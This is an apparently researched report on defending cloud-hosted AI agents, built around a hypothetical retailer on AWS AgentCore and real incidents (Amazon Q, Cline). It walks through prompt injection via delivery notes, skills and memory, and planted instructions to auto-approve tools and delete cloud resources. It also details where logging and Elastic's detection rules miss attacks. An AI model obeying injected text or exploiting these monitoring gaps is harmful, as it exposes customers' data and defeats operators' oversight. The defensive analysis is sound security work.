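AWS's *Agentic security* recommends that no single component combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out. When these capabilities are split between components, the agent most likely to follow an attacker's instructions lacks the permissions and tools to do much with them.

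The support agent has all three. The retailer could remove one source of untrusted text by giving the delivery notes to a second agent with no tools. That agent would read each note and pick from a short list such as "leave with neighbour", "ring the bell" or "other", and the support agent would see only the choice. An attacker might make the second agent pick the wrong option, so a parcel could end up with the wrong neighbour, but the attacker's sentences wouldn't reach the support agent.

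This works only if the software between the agents rejects anything that isn't on the list. If the second agent writes a free-text summary, the summary can still contain an instruction, and the pair then has the same three capabilities that the support agent had alone.

The chat can't be split like this because the visitor both writes the untrusted text and receives the reply. The only remaining option is to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. With a customer token, the agent can read only the order data of the customer in the chat, so sending it to them does no harm.

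The objection that useful agents need broad access is stronger here than it is for roles. A finance assistant that reads suppliers' emails, checks their bank details and writes back needs all three capabilities for its ordinary work. The retailer could let it only draft emails, but an employee would then have to read and send each one.

### Human approval

An agent can also do harm when its role is correctly scoped. The stock agent has to order goods, so an attacker who steers it could order 10,000 umbrellas from a real supplier. The cloud's access controls would allow the order, but an employee who approves large orders could ask who requested it.

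AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent changes high-value production data, starts a financial transaction or sends sensitive information outside the company. Rittenhouse and Johnson say that high-impact actions should need a person's approval however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. They also recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access, which helps if somebody approves the wrong deletion.

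Approvals become less useful as they become more frequent. Brandwine compares the people who approve agents' actions to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop reacting after enough false ones. He says constant approval puts people in an unfair position, and he doesn't think human oversight is necessarily the gold standard. Amazon sells automated controls, so this view suits its business, but AWS's security staff describe the same risk, and it matches most people's experience of clicking "OK".

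If the support agent has 2,000 conversations a day and makes three tool calls in each, the retailer needs 50 hours of staff time a day to approve every call at 30 seconds each. If an employee reviews only 40 large refunds, the work takes 20 minutes and they have a reasonable chance of noticing something odd.

The approval screen should also show the employee the actual amount, recipient and record, taken from the tool call. If the agent writes the summary, an attacker who steers the agent can influence what the employee sees. The approval should apply only to that call, and the agent shouldn't be able to switch the approval step off, as the forged agent's builder did in AgentForger. Even a careful employee can't stop calls made with stolen credentials, because those calls never reach the approval screen.

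AWS suggests giving agents more freedom as they build up a good record. A company logs what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened, then moves reliable operations from prior approval to review afterwards. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but a good record is weak evidence of how an agent would behave under attack. An agent that handled 10,000 genuine refunds correctly may never have faced a determined attacker, so the company would have to include deliberate attacks in the evaluation.

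The law may limit companies' choice about this. Clubic notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for demonstrable human oversight of high-risk systems and makes no exception for fast, repetitive work. The requirement is more likely to affect the retailer's hiring agent than an agent that looks up parcels.

### What is available and what anyone has tested

| Control | Status in December 2026 | What the customer still has to do |
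|---|---|---|
| Policy in AgentCore | Part of AgentCore since March 2026 | Write the rules and send every tool call through the gateway |
| AWS's design for passing on user authority | Published with sample code | Build it, and organise the data by user or department |
| AWS IAM for Agents | Preview | Use the identities in access policies and narrow the roles |
| AWS IAM Credential Broker | Public preview since November 29 | Connect its login service and each outside service |
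| AWS Greenlight | Preview | Check that the rules say what the company means |
| Google's separate agent identities | Available | Select one for each agent at deployment |
| Microsoft's separate agent identities | Assigned on publication | Grant each published agent its permissions |

None of this shows how well the controls work against an attacker. AWS's August design includes code and policies but no attack tests. When Amazon launched Policy in AgentCore, it said the checks take milliseconds and quoted satisfied customers, but did not report how many attacks the checks stopped or how many legitimate tasks they blocked.

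A useful evaluation would report both numbers, since an engine that denied every call would stop every attack. Wrongly blocking even 2% of calls would interrupt 120 legitimate calls a day for an agent that makes 6,000. The agent might recover from some of these by trying another approach, so the evaluation should also count the tasks that customers failed to finish. Goel's small experiment at least compared unsafe behaviour with and without each defence.

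The lack of attack tests matters less for controls that limit what credentials can do. If a set of credentials has no permission to read another customer's orders, the cloud will refuse the request however the attacker words the prompt. The main uncertainty is whether the retailer has configured everything correctly and closed the other routes to those orders. The retailer could check this without waiting for AWS by having a tester log in as one invented customer and try to reach another's order through the chat, through the agent's memory and with credentials copied from the machine.

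Such a test gets harder when agents run on several platforms. Van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, told Observer that large companies will have agents across different clouds and business applications, and she doesn't think the industry has worked out how to govern them as one environment. If the retailer's hiring agent ran on Google's platform and called the finance agent on AWS, a narrow AWS role would limit only the finance agent. Someone would have to check the hiring agent's Google permissions separately and decide what the finance agent should do when the hiring agent asks it about salaries.

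## Telling an attacker's actions from the agent's own

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger knows her home address, and the retailer suspects its support agent. An investigator opens CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, and finds that the agent's execution role read her order. The role had permission, the call came from the agent's usual virtual machine, and the agent makes thousands of similar calls a day. The entry would look the same whether an attacker had manipulated the agent or the customer had asked about her own parcel.

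An attacker who steers an agent uses the agent's role and network address, and often the same actions the agent ordinarily takes. CloudTrail can therefore show which identity made an API call, but not whose request led to it. To attribute the call, an investigator has to trace it to the text that caused it and, if possible, to whoever wrote that text.

Monitoring the victim's own network may not help. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers a demonstration in which injected instructions made ChatGPT leak data from a user's mailbox by opening web addresses. According to the catalogue, those requests came from OpenAI's infrastructure, not the victim's computer or company network.

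### Linking a cloud call to the text behind it

If the stranger got the address through instructions in a delivery note, the evidence is spread over several records:

| Record | What it would contain | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An ordinary question about a parcel | All of it, if the operator hasn't switched on the agent's runtime logs |
| Loaded skills | The returns procedure, if the agent loaded it | The exact version, if the skill came from a Git repository that has since changed |
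| Tool calls and results | The order numbers, and the record with the attacker's note in it | The note, if the operator logs calls but not results |
| Cloud call | The role, action, time and network address | The conversation that led to it |
| Memory | Anything the agent stored about the exchange | The original text, if somebody has deleted or changed it |

An investigator with only the prompts would find nothing suspicious, because the malicious text arrived in a tool result. In the guidance that Help Net Security covered, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. These logs would hold a second copy of customers' addresses, so the retailer should restrict who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them.

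The investigator also needs a shared identifier to link these records. AgentCore's runtime logs include a session identifier, but the CloudTrail entry for a database read identifies the role rather than the session. Matching the records by time may be ambiguous, because an agent that makes 6,000 tool calls a day averages about four a minute, and more when the site is busy. The order-lookup tool could solve this by logging the session identifier with the request ID that AWS returns for each call, which CloudTrail also records. Customer tokens would also help, because each customer's session would use separate temporary credentials and CloudTrail records which credentials signed a call.

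With those links, the investigator can trace the cloud call back to the tool call, then to the session and everything the model had read in it. The delivery note leads to the account that placed the order, but a malicious skill might lead only to a marketplace account that somebody opened a week before publishing it.

Even a complete set of records doesn't prove which text caused the call. The investigator could rerun the session in a test environment, several times with the note and several times without it, using the same model version and invented customer data. The repeats are needed because models don't respond the same way every time. If the agent looks up other people's orders only when the note is present, the note is probably the cause.

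#### What AgentCore leaves out of CloudTrail

Torkura examined the logs from Mitigant's simulated attack. By default, CloudTrail records calls that manage AgentCore's resources, such as listing agents or memory stores. It records calls that read or write a memory, start a code-interpreter session or invoke an agent only if the customer turns on an extra category called data events. Without data events, most of the attack didn't appear in CloudTrail.

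Turning on this logging also produces many routine entries, and only a small fraction of the log came from the attack. CloudTrail still hides the text that a caller writes to memory. It can show that the support agent's role wrote to the finance agent's memory on Tuesday, but not whether the text was a harmless note or an instruction to forward invoices.

### Elastic's two detection rules

Credential theft is easier to detect than steering because the thief's calls don't match any tool call in the agent's own logs, and they may come from an unfamiliar address or use different client software. Thieves also tend to explore a role's permissions, which an agent that looks up parcels has no reason to do.

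Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, has published two detection rules for AgentCore, which are saved searches that run every few minutes and raise an alert when they find a match. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* searches CloudTrail for an AgentCore role that successfully calls an AWS service it has not called before. It excludes services agents normally use, including those for models, logs, container images and AgentCore itself.

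Despite its title, the rule doesn't check where a call came from. Elastic leaves the investigator to compare the network address and client software with the agent's usual ones. A new integration causes a false alarm, so the support agent would probably set off the rule the first time it read the orders table. After that, the database service would no longer count as new, and a thief could copy the whole table without setting off another alert.

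The list of excluded services keeps routine activity from flooding the security team with alerts, but it also exempts most of AgentCorruption. Zenity's researchers used six kinds of permission, five of which involve only services on the list. Only the sixth, reading stored secrets, could have triggered the rule.

The rule also does not cover calls that the cloud refuses. If the retailer has given its agent a narrow role, most of a thief's attempts to explore that role will be refused, so the retailer needs a separate alert for refused calls. The retailer would also have to add its own role names to the search, because the rule matches only names that follow AgentCore's usual patterns.

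The second rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, searches the messages that callers send to an agent. It raises an alert if a message refers to the metadata service or to AWS keys by name, or if it combines common jailbreak phrases with a request to reveal secrets or send data elsewhere. It raises the alert even if the model refused, which is useful because an attacker often needs several attempts, and an early alert gives the operator time to block them.

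Security testers and people with an innocent interest in the subject can set off this rule. A company that teaches cloud computing might get frequent false alarms, whereas few people asking about a parcel have a reason to mention the metadata service. The rule needs the agent's runtime logs, which the operator has to collect. It checks only the caller's message, so it misses instructions in a web page, a tool result or a skill.

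Here is how the two rules would probably respond to attacks on the retailer, assuming it had turned on the necessary logs and added its role names:

| Event | Rule for roles | Rule for prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor asks the agent for its cloud credentials | No alert until somebody uses them | Alert |
| A script in a skill sends the credentials out | No alert until somebody uses them | No alert |
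| A thief reads stored secrets for the first time | Alert, if the agent had never used that service | No alert |
| A thief reads another agent's memory | No alert | No alert |
| A delivery note makes the agent read other customers' orders | No alert, if the agent already uses the orders table | No alert |

Neither rule detects the steering attack in the last row. The retailer could write its own rule to flag conversations in which the agent looks up orders from several unrelated customers. A shared office computer might cause an occasional false alarm, but the rule would at least check for the behaviour that harms customers.

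More general monitoring starts by learning what an agent normally does. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, because systems designed around human users can mistake an agent's ordinary activity for an attack. But if an attacker is already steering the agent during that period, the system will treat the attacker's activity as normal too.

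### Responding to a takeover

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, disabling tools and restricting data access all at once. They also recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent without waiting for a person to confirm. A small team working by hand will have to choose an order, and this one makes sense for most takeovers:

1. Revoke the role's active sessions and suspend the agent. AWS can reject credentials issued before a chosen time, which locks out a thief who has only those. A running agent simply fetches new ones, so revocation alone doesn't stop somebody who is steering it.
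2. Cut outbound traffic. This stops a malicious script from sending out fresh credentials, and stops the agent from collecting new instructions from an attacker's web page. The team should also preserve the session's files, which may disappear when the virtual machine expires.
3. Remove the malicious skill or injected text. The team has to remove it from its source and from every agent that has a copy, after saving one copy as evidence.
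4. Inspect memory. This includes the memory of every agent that the role could write to, which is all twelve if the retailer used the broad default role. The team should copy suspicious records before deleting them, because CloudTrail doesn't keep their text.
5. Replace exposed secrets. The team should disable old keys as soon as possible, but wait to give the agent new ones until it has finished the earlier steps. Otherwise the attacker may collect the replacements.

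Elastic also advises reviewing everything the role did after the first suspicious call. If the attacker invoked the finance agent, for example, the team has to repeat these steps for that agent.

Changing credentials alone isn't enough to end a takeover, because malicious skills and planted memories keep working afterwards. It also may not stop an attacker who steers the agent through the chat window, since that attacker may never have had any credentials.

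### Planted instructions in Amazon Q

In July 2025, a hacker added destructive instructions to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that runs on developers' own computers. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the instructions told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. The hacker told the outlet that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

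The hacker got in through a conventional attack on the build system. AWS (2025) explained that somebody could propose a code change that extracted a repository access token from the build machine's memory when AWS's CodeBuild service ran it automatically. AWS acknowledged in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the extension's token had too many permissions. The token let the hacker commit code that went into an official release.

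Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* used public GitHub records to work out the sequence:

| Date in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | The hacker commits the instructions, and a script that adds them only to production builds |
| 17 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the planted code |
| 18 | Amazon's developers remove the script |
| 19 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
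| 23 | 404 Media publishes the story |

Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31 hours. The planted code was meant to start Amazon Q with all its tools approved and no request for confirmation. If it had worked, the assistant could have used whatever cloud access the developer had on that computer, and the cloud's log would have recorded the deletion of resources under the developer's identity.

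AWS inspected the planted code and concluded that a syntax error had prevented it from running or changing anything. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that the payload did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both accounts could be true if the extension started the code and the error stopped it before it did any harm. Because the code failed in both accounts, the case doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed the instructions.

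SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension. That total covers the extension's whole history, so it doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0.

Some of the evidence disappeared from GitHub. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the hacker's public activity. Zenity Labs found traces of a deleted complaint and a deleted release label in GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. Zenity Labs couldn't find the June code submission the hacker claimed to have made, or determine whether another account involved in the changes belonged to a bystander.

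The incident led Wiz to examine AWS's other public projects. In August 2025, it found that faulty filters let outsiders start builds in four of them, and it used the flaw to gain administrator access to a software library that the AWS Console relies on. AWS corrected the filters within two days. It then checked its build logs and CloudTrail, and said that nobody else had exploited the flaw. Outsiders can't verify that, but AWS was able to check because it had kept the logs.

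### The stolen Cline token

Attackers came closer to taking over a hosted agent in the case of Cline, another AI coding assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had a command shell, which Rizwan describes as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

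The agent could read the code and write to problem reports, but couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache of reusable build files with the job that published new versions each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache, then steal the publishing job's secrets when the job loaded those files. A review of the agent's permissions alone would not have revealed this risk.

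Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page showed no active tokens, so the replacement seemed to have worked.

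On February 17, somebody used the old token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant that the ClawHavoc skills had targeted, but contained no malware. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. The company now tests whether an old credential still works before considering its replacement complete.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the earlier part of the attack. He used GH Archive to recover a deleted GitHub issue from January 28 whose title contained instructions for Cline's agent. Someone had apparently copied the instructions from Khan's tests, which were publicly visible in a separate copy of the project, and used them twelve days before Khan published his findings.

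Bargury also had to separate Khan's accounts from the attacker's. In a statement included in the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested on a copy of Cline's project, not on the project itself. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably another bug hunter giving a demonstration. He couldn't recover all the attacker's files, and Cline describes how the injection could have worked but doesn't name the January report. The link between that report and the stolen token is therefore a well-supported inference.

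This was a real theft of credentials that very probably began with prompt injection. It falls just outside the definition of identity takeover used here because the token belonged to a publishing job rather than an agent's execution role.

### Confirmed takeovers of cloud agents' roles

There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of a real attacker taking over a cloud-hosted agent's execution role. This finding relies mainly on company disclosures, security research and coverage of cloud providers' threat reports. Government investigations and private incident-response work may include unpublished cases.

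Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 13 H1 2026 Is Out* (2026) quotes a Google finding that attackers used language models to harvest credentials and get from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud environment. Such attacks put developers' access at risk, but the finding isn't evidence that anyone took over a hosted agent.

In another case, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), intruders broke into an organisation's cloud and then built their own group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. An investigator might find agent activity throughout the logs, even though the attackers had not hijacked any of the victim's agents.

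Google has also found malware called Dustmaker that plants or changes files in the hidden project folders used by coding assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The group UNC6780 also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Attackers who do this already have some of the skills needed to attack a hosted agent.

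The count of zero is hard to interpret because many operators couldn't recognise a takeover. AgentCore's default CloudTrail settings leave out the calls that read another agent's memory or invoke it, and an attacker's steering of the agent can look like normal work even with every log turned on. A company that does discover a takeover may also have no reason to publish it.

Suppose there had been 50 takeovers, with a 10% chance that the victim noticed each one and a 20% chance that a victim who noticed would publish it. Each takeover would have a 2% chance of becoming public. If the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no reports would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 10% and 20% figures are invented, but the example shows that dozens of attacks could plausibly produce no public reports.

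The Amazon Q and Cline cases also became public under unusual conditions. Both left evidence in public code repositories, the Amazon Q hacker spoke to a journalist, and anyone could download the altered Cline package. When a support agent gives a stranger someone else's address, the evidence is in the retailer's private account, if the retailer keeps it.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against widespread credential theft than against widespread steering. Stolen credentials often produce calls from unfamiliar places, and security companies have a commercial interest in finding and publicising such thefts. If criminals were regularly stealing agents' credentials, somebody would probably have reported a case by now. Steering could be fairly common without anyone noticing.
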